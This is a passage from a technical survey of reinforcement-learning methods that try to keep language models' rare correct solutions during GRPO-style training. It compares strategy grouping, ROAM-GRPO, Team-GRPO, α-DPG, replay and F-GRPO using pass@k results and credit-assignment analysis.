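GRPO fell below the starting model on three of the four tests, the usual sign of sharpening. Strategy grouping beat GRPO on all four, and it beat the starting model on three and tied with it on HLE. This is stronger evidence for extended coverage than the Lean replication of the unlikeliness reward, because the curves rise above the starting model's at large k instead of only avoiding a decline. But the margins are modest, and the scores have no error bars.

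Two newer models gave similar but smaller results. On HLE with a limit of 64, Qwen3-8B scored 0.200 before training, 0.190 after GRPO and 0.217 with strategy grouping. The better of two other diversity methods scored 0.205. On the same test with a limit of 128, OLMo-3-7B scored the same after training with strategy grouping as it did before.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the extra solutions used new methods. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human solutions, sorted them into distinct methods and counted how many of these appeared in 32 samples from the model. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and as many on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five. This tests for new methods more directly than counting equations does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the researchers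 compared the trained model only with the starting model and not with the one trained with GRPO. Also, only correct solutions counted, so a more accurate model had more chances to cover a method.

The judge adds computation to each training step. It has several times as many parameters as the policy and reads eight full solutions per problem. Some of the models may write up to 20,480 tokens per solution, so a single query could exceed 160,000 tokens.

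### Asking for another method

Counting can reward an unusual method only if the policy happens to use it. In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) prompt the model for another method when all eight of its outputs for a problem are correct, a case in which GRPO would learn nothing from the group. They show the model the beginning of one of its solutions, labelled as the first method, and ask for a genuinely different second one.

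A judge model with 9 billion parameters checks whether the new solutions are sound and scores how similar each is to the original, from 0 for certainly different to 100 for certainly the same. The trainer discards solutions with the wrong answer, unsound reasoning or a similarity of 95 or more. It then trains the model directly on the most different remaining solution and on the shortest correct solution from the original group, which helps preserve the old method. The threshold is lenient, since it allows solutions that score 90, which means the methods are probably the same.

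Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2b on 1,000 hard problems from MATH, then tested it on 400 MATH problems and 400 harder olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. When they switched the method on after 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, pass@16 on Omni-MATH peaked at 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO alone. Using the method from the start gave a peak of 43.2%. On the MATH problems, it peaked at 89.8%, below GRPO's 91.0%.

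Single attempts became much less reliable. At step 6,000, the model trained with the method from the start had a pass@1 of 55.5% on MATH, compared with 69.7% for the GRPO model. Comparing peak scores also favours runs that fluctuate, and Duan and Thomson say training was not fully stable.

They used Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger language model, to count the methods in each set of 16 attempts at the end of training. On MATH, the model trained with their method attempted 0.84 more methods per problem than the GRPO model, but only 0.25 more among correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the differences were 0.65 and 0.10. Most of the extra methods therefore did not lead to correct solutions.

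Sandhu and colleagues tested MIPS against counting, but none of the other papers compares its method with any other method in the table below. The papers' test scores therefore can't show which definition of rarity works best.

| Method | Unit of rarity | Who or what judges sameness | Extra cost | Largest k tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | Finished outcome | Exact match by a program | Almost none | No pass@k; recovery rate |
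| MIPS | Finished outcome | Exact match by a program | Training a second model | No pass@k; up to a million samples |
| UCPO | Complete text | No judgement; uses the text's probability | Almost none | 64 |
| Strategy grouping | Solution strategy | Language model with 32 or 72 billion parameters | Judge reads every group | 256 |
| ROAM-GRPO | Method different from a given solution | Language model with 9 billion parameters | Extra solutions and judge calls on solved problems | 16 |

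## How subtracting the group average changes a bonus

Counting and ranking both make an output's reward depend on the rest of its group. A correct answer earns less if another output repeats it, and a proof's rank changes if a more likely proof appears. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with such rewards, subtracting the group's average reward changes what training optimises. Some bonuses lose more than half their strength, and in groups of two they can vanish.

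### Why the average stops being neutral

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward to reduce noise. Each sampled output pushes the parameters in the direction that raises its own log-probability, in proportion to its advantage. If every output had the same advantage, these pushes would cancel on average, because probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all rise. Subtracting a number from an output's reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the number doesn't depend on that output.

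With ordinary rewards, the average reward of the other outputs meets this condition. GRPO's average also includes the output's own reward, but according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), this only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller learning rate.

The condition fails when an output influences the rewards of the others. Let own(y) be the reward that output y can expect for itself, and let effect(y) be the total reward that the other G − 1 outputs can expect when y is in their group. The average update then favours outputs with a high value of

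own(y) + w · effect(y)

To raise the group's expected total reward, the weight w on y's effect on the other outputs' rewards must be +1, because the total includes those rewards as well as y's own. If the trainer subtracts nothing, w = 0. GRPO subtracts the average of the other G − 1 rewards, which includes 1/(G − 1) of y's total effect on them, so w = −1/(G − 1). An output therefore loses credit for raising the others' rewards and gains credit for lowering them, which Gao and colleagues compare to a zero-sum tournament.

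Consider a diversity bonus that pays each output its average distance from the rest of the group. Distance is mutual, so an output adds as much to the others' bonuses in total as it earns itself. The true gradient of the group's total counts the bonus twice, once for the output and once for the others. GRPO gives it a weight of 1 − 1/(G − 1):

| Group size | Weight in the true gradient | Weight under GRPO | Share kept | Coefficient needed to restore it |
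|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None works |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 times the original |
| 8 | 2 | 6/7 | 3/7 | 7/3 times the original |
| 32 | 2 | 30/31 | 15/31 | 31/15 times the original |

The share never reaches one half. How much this matters depends on the goal. A designer who wants to credit each output only for its own novelty would choose a weight of 1, and GRPO comes within about 3% of that at G = 32. Gao and colleagues consider this goal legitimate but point out that nobody would want to credit an output for lowering the others' rewards. For a symmetric bonus like this one, their result matters most in small groups.

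The theorem covers bonuses included in the reward before the group average is subtracted. Strategy grouping and UCPO multiply the advantage after that step, so these shares don't apply to them.

### A frequency bonus in groups of two

Subtracting the group average can cancel the bonus from inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the answer's share of the group. In a group of two, two different correct answers each have a share of one half and receive a reward of 2, while two identical correct answers have a share of 1 and each receive a reward of 1. Rewards are equal within each group, so all four advantages are zero.

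In a group of two answers, one correct and one wrong, Sinha and colleagues' method gives rewards of 2 and 0, so subtracting the average gives advantages of +1 and −1. Plain GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would give +0.5 and −0.5. The bonus therefore only doubles the size of the update, and the usual division removes that difference, so the method is identical to plain GRPO in groups of two.

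Groups of two preserved coverage best in the experiments of Plyusov and colleagues. Anyone who chose that group size for this reason would gain nothing from adding a frequency bonus.

The bonus begins to have an effect with three outputs. If two give answer A and one gives answer B, all correct, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The advantages are −0.5 for each copy of A and +1 for B. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would settle under a nearly identical reward, which splits one unit of credit among the copies of a correct answer. GRPO reached 61% of the best possible expected number of different correct answers with groups of two, and 100% with groups of four and eight. The subtraction is therefore a poor explanation for any weakness of inverse probability scaling at the group sizes researchers normally use.

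### Crediting what an output adds

The proposed correction, *Team-GRPO*, gives each output credit for what it adds to the group. If R(S) is the total reward of a set of outputs S, calculated as if S were the whole group, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = R(group) − G/(G − 1) · R(group without i)

The second term doesn't depend on output i, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The factor G/(G − 1) makes up for the missing output. With ordinary rewards, the formula reduces to the output's reward minus the average reward of the other outputs.

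Applied to inverse probability scaling with G = 2, where a correct answer on its own has a share of 1 and earns 1, it gives these values:

| Pair | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Team-GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different correct answers | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Two identical correct answers | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One correct, one wrong | 2, 0 | +1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Two wrong answers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

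Correct answers now gain probability only when they differ from each other. A wrong answer gets no direct penalty in these pairs, but it loses probability when the correct answers gain it.

For bonuses built from pairwise distances, the correction takes only a little arithmetic because the trainer has already computed every distance. If a language model judges the whole group at once, the correction requires G extra judgements per group. At G = 2, removing one output leaves no pair to compare, so Gao and colleagues replace the second term with an estimate based on the remaining output and the rest of the batch.

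A larger coefficient can have the same effect when the bonus is symmetric, meaning that both outputs in a pair receive the same amount, and the group has more than two outputs. It generally can't when the bonus also depends on each output's quality. For example, DARLING, a 2025 method, multiplies quality by distance from the group, so in a pair with qualities 0.9 and 0.3, the better output gets three times as much for the same distance. GRPO gives this imbalance extra weight, although it isn't part of the true gradient, and changing the coefficient scales the imbalance and the rest of the bonus together. With graded quality and continuous distances, the best coefficient found in a search recovered 11%, 89% and 96% of the optimum at group sizes of 2, 4 and 8.

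Crediting an output for its effect on the rest of its group can also reward wrong outputs, depending on how the designer defines the group's value. *Poly-EPO* (2026) multiplies correctness by the number of strategies in a set, so it can reinforce an attempt at a new strategy before that strategy succeeds. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) also shares credit across a group, but an output with zero reward adds nothing to its measure of the group's value.

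### The experiments

Gao and colleagues first checked the theorem by listing every possible group for small sets of answers. The predicted and calculated updates agreed to within rounding error. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to choose one of four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for answers that differed from the rest of the group. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read the exact probability it gave each option.

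With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option whether the bonus coefficient was 0, 1 or 5. Team-GRPO settled at probabilities of about 0.54, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04 for the options, close to the predicted optimum. GRPO with groups of four gave the best option a probability of 0.88, and tripling the coefficient brought it to the same distribution as Team-GRPO. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact endpoint, the differences from the predicted probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

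GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, provided a more realistic test. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the aim was to match the distribution of real answers from that country. The reward favoured common survey answers but fell when other outputs in the group gave the same answer. This table shows the squared error on 510 unseen questions after 200 steps. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

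| Training method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO collapsed to a single answer on nearly every question and ended much further from human opinion than the untrained model. Larger groups prevented most of that damage, but the error was still more than twice Team-GRPO's. Training without subtracting the group average gave an error of 0.131, so in groups of two, subtracting the average was worse than not subtracting it. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help GRPO at either group size tested (2 and 4).

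NoveltyBench measures how varied and useful a model's answers to open-ended requests are. Gao and colleagues used a reward equal to quality times diversity and tested ten answers to each of 400 requests. *Utility* combines quality and novelty across the ten answers. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
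| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO improved single answers most and made the set of answers more repetitive. With groups of two outputs (G = 2), raising its diversity coefficient from 1 to 2 reduced the number of distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65. This fits the theory, because the distance between two outputs in such a group only magnifies the difference in their quality. Team-GRPO still led in utility when the researchers compared models that had moved equally far from the untrained one.

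None of these experiments involves theorem proving or verified mathematics. In the opinion task, diversity is part of the target, whereas coverage in mathematics depends on whether an unusual method solves additional problems.

Two other papers apply similar credit rules in settings closer to that one. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each mathematical solution, right or wrong, a bonus equal to the change in the group's diversity when that solution is left out. Gao and colleagues show that this is Team-GRPO's rule applied to that measure of diversity. Adding the bonus to GRPO raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. The baseline was GRPO without a bonus, so the result doesn't show whether this way of assigning credit works better than subtracting the group average.

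In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that returns 0 or 1 for the task of finding every irreducible set of causes for an outcome, such as each combination of faults that crashes a server. An accepted proposal earns credit only for the coverage that the group would lose without it, so exact duplicates earn nothing. On logic problems with known solutions, the method recovered most of these sets, while methods that scored each proposal separately recovered no more than a quarter. This supports the principle with a binary verifier, but mathematical proofs lack this task's precise test for redundancy.

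### What follows for likelihood ranks

Gao and colleagues don't analyse the unlikeliness reward, which gives a correct output less reward the more likely it is compared with the others in its group. The conclusions below are inferences from their theorem and aren't backed by experiments.

An output's rank, counted from 0, is the number of likelier outputs in its group. In a group of 32, the ranks always add up to 496, so if one output's rank rises, the others' ranks must fall by the same total. The paper treats such constant-sum rewards as a separate case. An output's effect on the others is the opposite of its own bonus, which makes GRPO's weight G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. Subtracting the average would thus strengthen a bonus based on rank alone by about 3% in groups of 32 and double it in groups of two. The true gradient of the group's total would give this bonus no weight, because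 the total is fixed.

He and colleagues multiply the rank discount by the verifier's result, so the total is no longer constant. One can still work out the effect by comparing outputs in pairs:

- **Two correct outputs:** the less likely one gains a rank and the other does not. The total is fixed, so GRPO strengthens this comparison by G/(G − 1).
- **One correct and one wrong output:** the correct one gains a rank only if the wrong one is likelier. The total varies, and for the correct output GRPO gives this comparison the same weight as training without a subtracted average.
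- **Two wrong outputs:** neither earns anything.

The shares of 0, 1/3 and 3/7 therefore don't apply to the unlikeliness reward. Subtracting the average doesn't make this reward favor rare correct outputs any less, so the subtraction can't explain why the bonus failed to extend coverage in the Lean replication, which used groups of 32.

Team-GRPO would also be a poor correction here. It would remove the direct competition between correct outputs, which is the main purpose of the bonus, and leave only a preference that depends on the wrong outputs. It would even credit a wrong output for being likely. Suppose 16 of 32 outputs are correct. If a wrong output is the most likely in the group instead of the least likely, each correct output moves down one rank and its reward rises by 0.25/32. The group's total reward rises by 0.125, and Team-GRPO would credit all of that increase to the wrong output,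 whereas GRPO lowers that output's advantage by about 0.004.

These calculations include the subtraction but not the division by the standard deviation that He and colleagues also use. The ranks change as the policy changes, so the theorem gives the direction of each update but not where training will end.

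## Protecting rare solutions without a bonus for rank or frequency

A proof can be improbable because training has suppressed it or because the starting model rarely generated it. The unlikeliness reward treats both cases alike because it depends only on the current policy. A method that also uses the starting model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases and counteract only the decreases that occurred during training. Other methods reduce how much the policy learns from problems it already solves, without comparing correct outputs with each other.

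### Aiming for the starting model's correct outputs

Kruszewski and colleagues, who blame the reverse KL divergence for the loss of rare solutions, propose a method called α-DPG (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient). It aims explicitly at the filtered model described earlier. If Z is the starting model's success rate on a problem, the target probability p(y) of a correct output is π₀(y)/Z, and that of a wrong output is 0. Output y earns

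r(y) = min( (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

where π is the current policy. The trainer then subtracts the average reward of the other outputs for the same problem. The number α selects the divergence that training minimises, from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. These are the rewards before the subtraction:

| Output | p(y)/π(y) | Reward at α = 0.25 | Reward at α = 0.999 |
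|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, at a tenth of its target probability | 10 | 4.62 | 0.002 |
| Correct, at its target probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, at twice its target probability | 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under α-DPG, a correct proof whose probability equals its target gets a reward of 0, whether that probability is one in two or one in a million. The unlikeliness reward would rank the one-in-a-million proof last in its group and give it the full bonus. α-DPG gives extra reward only when a proof's probability is below its target, so a strange output that the starting model almost never wrote gains nothing from being strange. At the first step, the policy and the starting model assign the same probabilities, so every correct output has the ratio 1/Z and gets the same reward. Rewards differ only once training starts to favour some correct outputs over others.

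The comparison also removes most of the advantage that the unlikeliness reward gives long outputs, because a long proof has a low probability under both models. But small changes in token probabilities still add up. If every token of a 500-token proof becomes 1% less likely, the probability of the whole proof falls to 0.7% of what it was. These ratios could become very noisy for models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

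A low α protects rare answers but tolerates many wrong ones. In the earlier three-answer example, the target assigns probability 0.889 to the common correct answer and 0.111 to the rare one. Suppose one policy always writes the common answer, and another writes both correct answers in the target ratio but is sometimes wrong. The second policy is closer to the target at α = 0.25 if it errs less than about 30% of the time, but at α = 0.999 it must err less than about 0.01% of the time.

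The trainer doesn't know Z, so it estimates Z from the four outputs it samples for each problem. Taken literally, the paper's formula for this estimate means that when only one of the four outputs is correct, as can happen on hard theorems, that output's estimated ratio p(y)/π(y) is always 4. At α = 0.25 it therefore earns 1.83, however unlikely training has made it. The unlikeliness reward has a similar problem when a group contains only one correct proof. The actual code may behave differently, because Kruszewski and colleagues report that training at low α is unstable without a reward limit of 10, which no reward could reach under this formula. They also tried estimating Z from 128 outputs of the starting model, which avoids this fixed ratio, but saw no clear improvement.

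### Precision and coverage in Lean

The experiment used the same prover and the same 200 held-out theorems as their test of the unlikeliness reward. The results for that reward and for plain GRPO are repeated here for comparison:

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 2.62 |
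| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 2.52 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 2.04 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 67.7 | 86.0 | 2.13 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |

Raising α increases single-attempt accuracy but reduces coverage. At α = 0.999, the method behaves almost like plain GRPO. At α = 0.25, it had the highest coverage of any method in the comparison and beat the unlikeliness reward at every k from 4 upwards. With 256 attempts, it proved four more theorems than the starting model.

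The unlikeliness reward does better in this table than you would expect from the argument against it. It is nearly tied with α-DPG at α = 0.9 on both scores. α-DPG at α = 0.96 looks better than either, but the neighbouring settings of 0.95 and 0.97 reached only 84.5% and 81.5% at 256 attempts. The drop of nine theorems between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 indicates how much chance affects single runs. The runs also used different group sizes, four for α-DPG and 32 for the unlikeliness reward.

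Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual theorems. They called a theorem easy if at least 80% of a model's 256 proofs were valid, medium if 20–80% were, hard if some but fewer than 20% were, and unsolved if none were. The next table shows how many theorems moved between these classes during training. It leaves out plain GRPO because the published counts for that run don't match its pass@256.

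| Change during training | α-DPG, α = 0.25 | Unlikeliness reward | α-DPG, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium to easy | 26 | 53 | 53 |
| Hard to medium or easy | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| Unsolved to solved | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Solved to unsolved | 3 | 7 | 16 |

All three models solved six or seven theorems that the starting model had failed to prove. They differed in how many theorems they lost, meaning ones the starting model had proved and they did not. Most of the lost theorems had been hard before training. So the gain in coverage at α = 0.25 comes mainly from losing fewer theorems. Some of these gains and losses are luck, since a model that proves a theorem once in 256 attempts may fail to prove it in the next 256.

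The target keeps the starting model's ratios between correct proofs, so a rare proof stays rare relative to a common one. Inverse probability scaling instead pushes their probabilities toward being equal. Keeping the ratios may be enough for coverage, because a policy that matched the target would prove every theorem the starting model could ever prove, on the first attempt. All the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter prover, and the researchers say they haven't shown that the method works on other tasks or larger models.

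### Replaying stored solutions

α-DPG still can't directly revive a proof that has stopped appearing. The replay method of Li and colleagues, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), can do so if the proof is in its store.

Before training, they sampled 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems from the starting model. For each problem, they stored up to three correct solutions whose embeddings were far apart. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 87% of the problems at least once, which yielded 19,065 stored solutions. The 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 80%, which yielded 16,930.

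During training, the trainer compares the probability of each token in a stored solution under the starting model and under the current policy. The weight of token t is

wₜ = max( 1 − π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ), 0 )

which is the share of its original probability that the token has lost. A token that has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 gets a weight of 0.5, and a token that has become more likely gets 0. A gate for the whole solution uses the same formula with the geometric mean of the token ratios. If the average token is at least as likely as before, the gate is 0 and the trainer ignores the solution. Otherwise the trainer raises the probability of the suppressed tokens, with a strength equal to the gate.

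The gate opens only slightly when a solution becomes less likely, because it averages over tokens. If a 200-token solution falls to a tenth of its original probability, its average token has lost only about 1%, so the gate is about 0.01. For the same fall relative to its target, α-DPG at α = 0.25 would give the solution 4.62. The gate's small response seems to matter, because when Li and colleagues replaced it with a gate that was fully open for any suppressed solution, the larger model changed little from its starting point and its average pass@1 dropped from 41.2% to 39.3%.

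The main results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. "Ungated replay" trains on all the stored solutions all the time, alongside GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B, pass@1 (%) | 0.5B, pass@8 (%) | 1.5B, pass@1 (%) | 1.5B, pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| GRPO with ungated replay | 21.7 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 59.3 |
| TAR | 24.9 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 61.1 |

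TAR had the best average of the methods tested in every column, but its lead over GRPO at pass@8 depends on very few problems. AMC23, one of the six benchmarks, has only 40 problems, and three of them account for most of the lead with the smaller model. With the larger model, two account for nearly all of it. Eight attempts are also far too few to tell whether a model has kept solutions it writes once in several hundred attempts.

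Li and colleagues found stronger support with a more direct measure, which counted a correct solution from the starting model as forgotten if training made it at least ten times less likely. By this measure, models trained with GRPO forgot many solutions, while those trained with TAR forgot between 0% and 4%. The rate under TAR was also low for solutions outside the store and for problems the model had never trained on, so replay did more than preserve the stored texts. Replay also recovered part of the variety that GRPO removed. The share of distinct equations in the larger model's outputs fell from 0.48 to 0.40 with GRPO and was 0.43 after TAR.

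The rarest solutions are probably missing from the store. Li and colleagues filled it by sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens. Even without these settings, a solution that the model writes once in 512 attempts would usually not appear among 128 samples.

Filling the store also required 960,000 outputs, compared with 180,000 for the larger model's three passes of GRPO with groups of eight. With the combined total, GRPO alone could have used groups of about 50. The paper doesn't compare replay with GRPO at that group size, which would show whether replay makes better use of the extra samples. However, a store can be reused across several training runs, whereas larger groups have to be sampled again for each run.

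### Learning less from solved problems

Plyusov and colleagues found that groups of common sizes often change the policy without including a rare correct answer. Their remedy, F-GRPO, doesn't try to identify such answers. If c of the G outputs in a group are correct, it multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − c/G)^γ

With γ = 0.5, the update from a group with one correct output out of eight keeps 94% of its usual strength, and the update from a group with seven correct keeps 35%. Within a group, rare and common correct solutions get the same advantage. The method can only help by weakening updates on problems the policy already solves. At full strength, those updates would keep reinforcing the answers the policy already produces most often and disturb its behaviour on other problems.

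The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with groups of eight. DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO that differ in details such as clipping.

| Training algorithm | Pass@1 (%), unweighted | Pass@1 (%), weighted | Pass@256 (%), unweighted | Pass@256 (%), weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.3 | 38.6 | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| DAPO | 39.4 | 40.5 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
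| CISPO | 39.5 | 39.5 | 73.2 | 76.8 |

The weighting raised average pass@256 in all nine combinations of three algorithms and three models, by 3.9 points on average, and never lowered average pass@1 in mathematics. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference, because about six problems from the two AIME tests account for over half of the 6.2-point gain with GRPO. Switching from GRPO to CISPO without weighting raised pass@256 by 9.1 points, more than the weighting did.

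F-GRPO with groups of eight also matched the coverage of plain GRPO with groups of 32 (70.3% and 70.1%) using a quarter of the samples, although its pass@1 was 0.6 points lower. In the maze experiment, F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 solved 75.9% to 96.5% of the mazes within 256 attempts, depending on the group size, compared with at most 76.9% for plain GRPO. This gain can't come from balancing several correct answers, because each maze had only one correct path.

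Smaller updates explain much of the improvement in language models. Since the weights are at most 1, F-GRPO changes the policy less than GRPO does. Plyusov and colleagues tested this by lowering GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction, and they compared several other methods on the same model:

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
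| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

The lower learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points. F-GRPO did slightly better on both measures, but when built on GRPO it only restored coverage to the starting model's level. An ordinary KL penalty did better at 256 attempts, but it had a lower pass@1 and required extra computation for the reference model.

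This comparison is a third independent test of the unlikeliness reward, in addition to the Lean replication and the experiments on small Qwen models. Accuracy didn't collapse here, even though the task was natural-language mathematics and the groups had eight outputs. The reward raised coverage by 5 points over GRPO, but lowering GRPO's learning rate raised it by practically the same amount without using likelihood. Any new rarity bonus should therefore have to beat GRPO with a lower learning rate as well as GRPO at its default settings.

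### Rewarding the group for one success

*Pass@k training*, which Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, also gives more weight to problems the policy rarely solves. It scores every set of k outputs from a group, and a set scores 1 if at least one of its outputs is correct. Each output then receives the average advantage of the sets it belongs to.

Let w be the number of wrong outputs in a group of G, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average team score R and its standard deviation σ are

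R = 1 − C(w, k)/C(G, k), σ = √(R(1 − R))

Every team with a correct member scores 1, so a correct output has the advantage

(1 − R)/σ

A team with a wrong member scores 0 only if its other k − 1 members are also wrong. A wrong output therefore has the advantage

(1 − R − C(w − 1, k − 1)/C(G − 1, k − 1))/σ

With G = 8 and k = 4, there are 70 possible teams. If one output is correct, half of the teams contain it, so R = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The correct output gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets about −0.14. If five outputs are correct, only three are wrong, so no team of four can fail. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing more from that group. The next table compares the advantage of each correct output under the three rules:

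| Correct outputs out of 8 | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 |

Pass@k training shifts effort towards hard problems much more sharply than F-GRPO does. Like F-GRPO, it treats all correct outputs in the same group equally. In the Lean comparison by Kruszewski and colleagues, a version of it slightly raised coverage but barely changed pass@1. That run used half the learning rate of the other methods, so the policy may have learned less.

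Focusing on problems with few successes also makes the method depend more on the labels for those problems. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tried pass@k training without known answers, treating the model's most common answer as correct. That label is least reliable on hard problems, and actual pass@k declined as training went on. Before it declined, the standard deviation of output length shrank to a narrow range of 400 to 650 tokens, while lengths stayed varied in training with known answers.

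### The claim that every gain has a price

Several of these methods improved both pass@1 and pass@k, but Liu (2026) claims in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that every rise in pass@1 lowers pass@k. The claim rests on a theorem about a simplified model of training.

In this model, a policy is a set of weights on strategies, such as factoring or the quadratic formula. It draws a strategy according to these weights and applies it to the problem. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem, so training can only change the weights. It multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's average success rate.

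Suppose also that each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers another. Every gain in pass@1 therefore makes the problems that depend on a lowered strategy less likely to be solved.

A loss on one problem isn't enough to bring the average pass@k curve below the starting model's. To show that the average curve does fall below it, Liu assumes that the problems with the lowest initial success rate depend entirely on strategies that do worse than the policy's average. Training lowers the weights of those strategies, so the hardest problems become harder. At large k, the easier problems are almost certain to be solved, so the hardest ones determine the difference between the curves, and the trained model must eventually fall behind.

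For example, suppose that strategy A solves 80% of the problems and strategy B solves the other 20%, each with certainty. Training moves the weights from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.99 and 0.01:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A's problems | 90% | 99% |
| Success rate on B's problems | 10% | 1% |
| Average pass@1 | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| Average pass@64 | 99.98% | 89.5% |

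The model's weakest assumption is that the policy uses the same weights for every problem, so it can't learn to use A on A's problems and B on B's. A policy that could do this would reach 100% on both measures. Language models choose their approach after reading the problem, and training might improve that choice. Liu proves that if each problem had its own independent policy and training followed the exact gradient, no problem would ever become less likely to be solved. The tradeoff thus comes from sharing strategies between problems, and nobody has measured how rigidly real models share them.

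Liu's other assumption is that some problems depend on a single strategy. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one for some problem. In Liu's counterexample, two specialists each solve their own problem with certainty, but a third strategy solves both problems 96% of the time and a third problem every time. Moving weight from the specialists to the third strategy can raise pass@1 without making any problem harder to solve. The "every" in the paper's title therefore holds only under the stated conditions. Liu uses this to reconcile the two sides of the dispute over sharpening, since the curves must cross when the hardest problems rely on weak strategies but need not cross otherwise.

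Results from real models fit a weaker version of the claim. In the α-DPG experiments, raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased pass@1 by 9.7 points and lowered pass@256 by 7 points, so the trained models showed a trade-off between the two metrics. But α = 0.25 improved both metrics over the starting model, as did CISPO on Qwen2.5-7B, with or without the weighting, and GRPO with groups of two.

These results don't refute the theorem, because it predicts a crossing at some sufficiently large k and the experiments stopped at 256. Liu gives the same answer for a diversity method that beat its starting model at every k tested, arguing that the method only postpones the loss to a larger k. With no limit on k, that answer is hard to disprove and matters little in practice. If both models can solve a problem at all, their pass@k on it approaches 100% as k grows, so a crossing at a very large k may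 involve a tiny difference. Liu's own evidence from a language model is a set of published scores for Qwen2.5-7B at five values of k. On one benchmark, GRPO led the starting model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 0.8 points at k = 256, and on the other the curves didn't cross.

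## Paying the bonus only after verification

The unlikeliness reward and inverse probability scaling both multiply the verifier's result, so a wrong output gets no reward, however rare it is. This rule, the *correctness gate*, matters because almost every possible output is rare. A policy's probabilities for one problem add up to 1, so at most 512 outputs can have a probability of 1/512 or more. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense, so a bonus for rarity alone would mostly reward nonsense.

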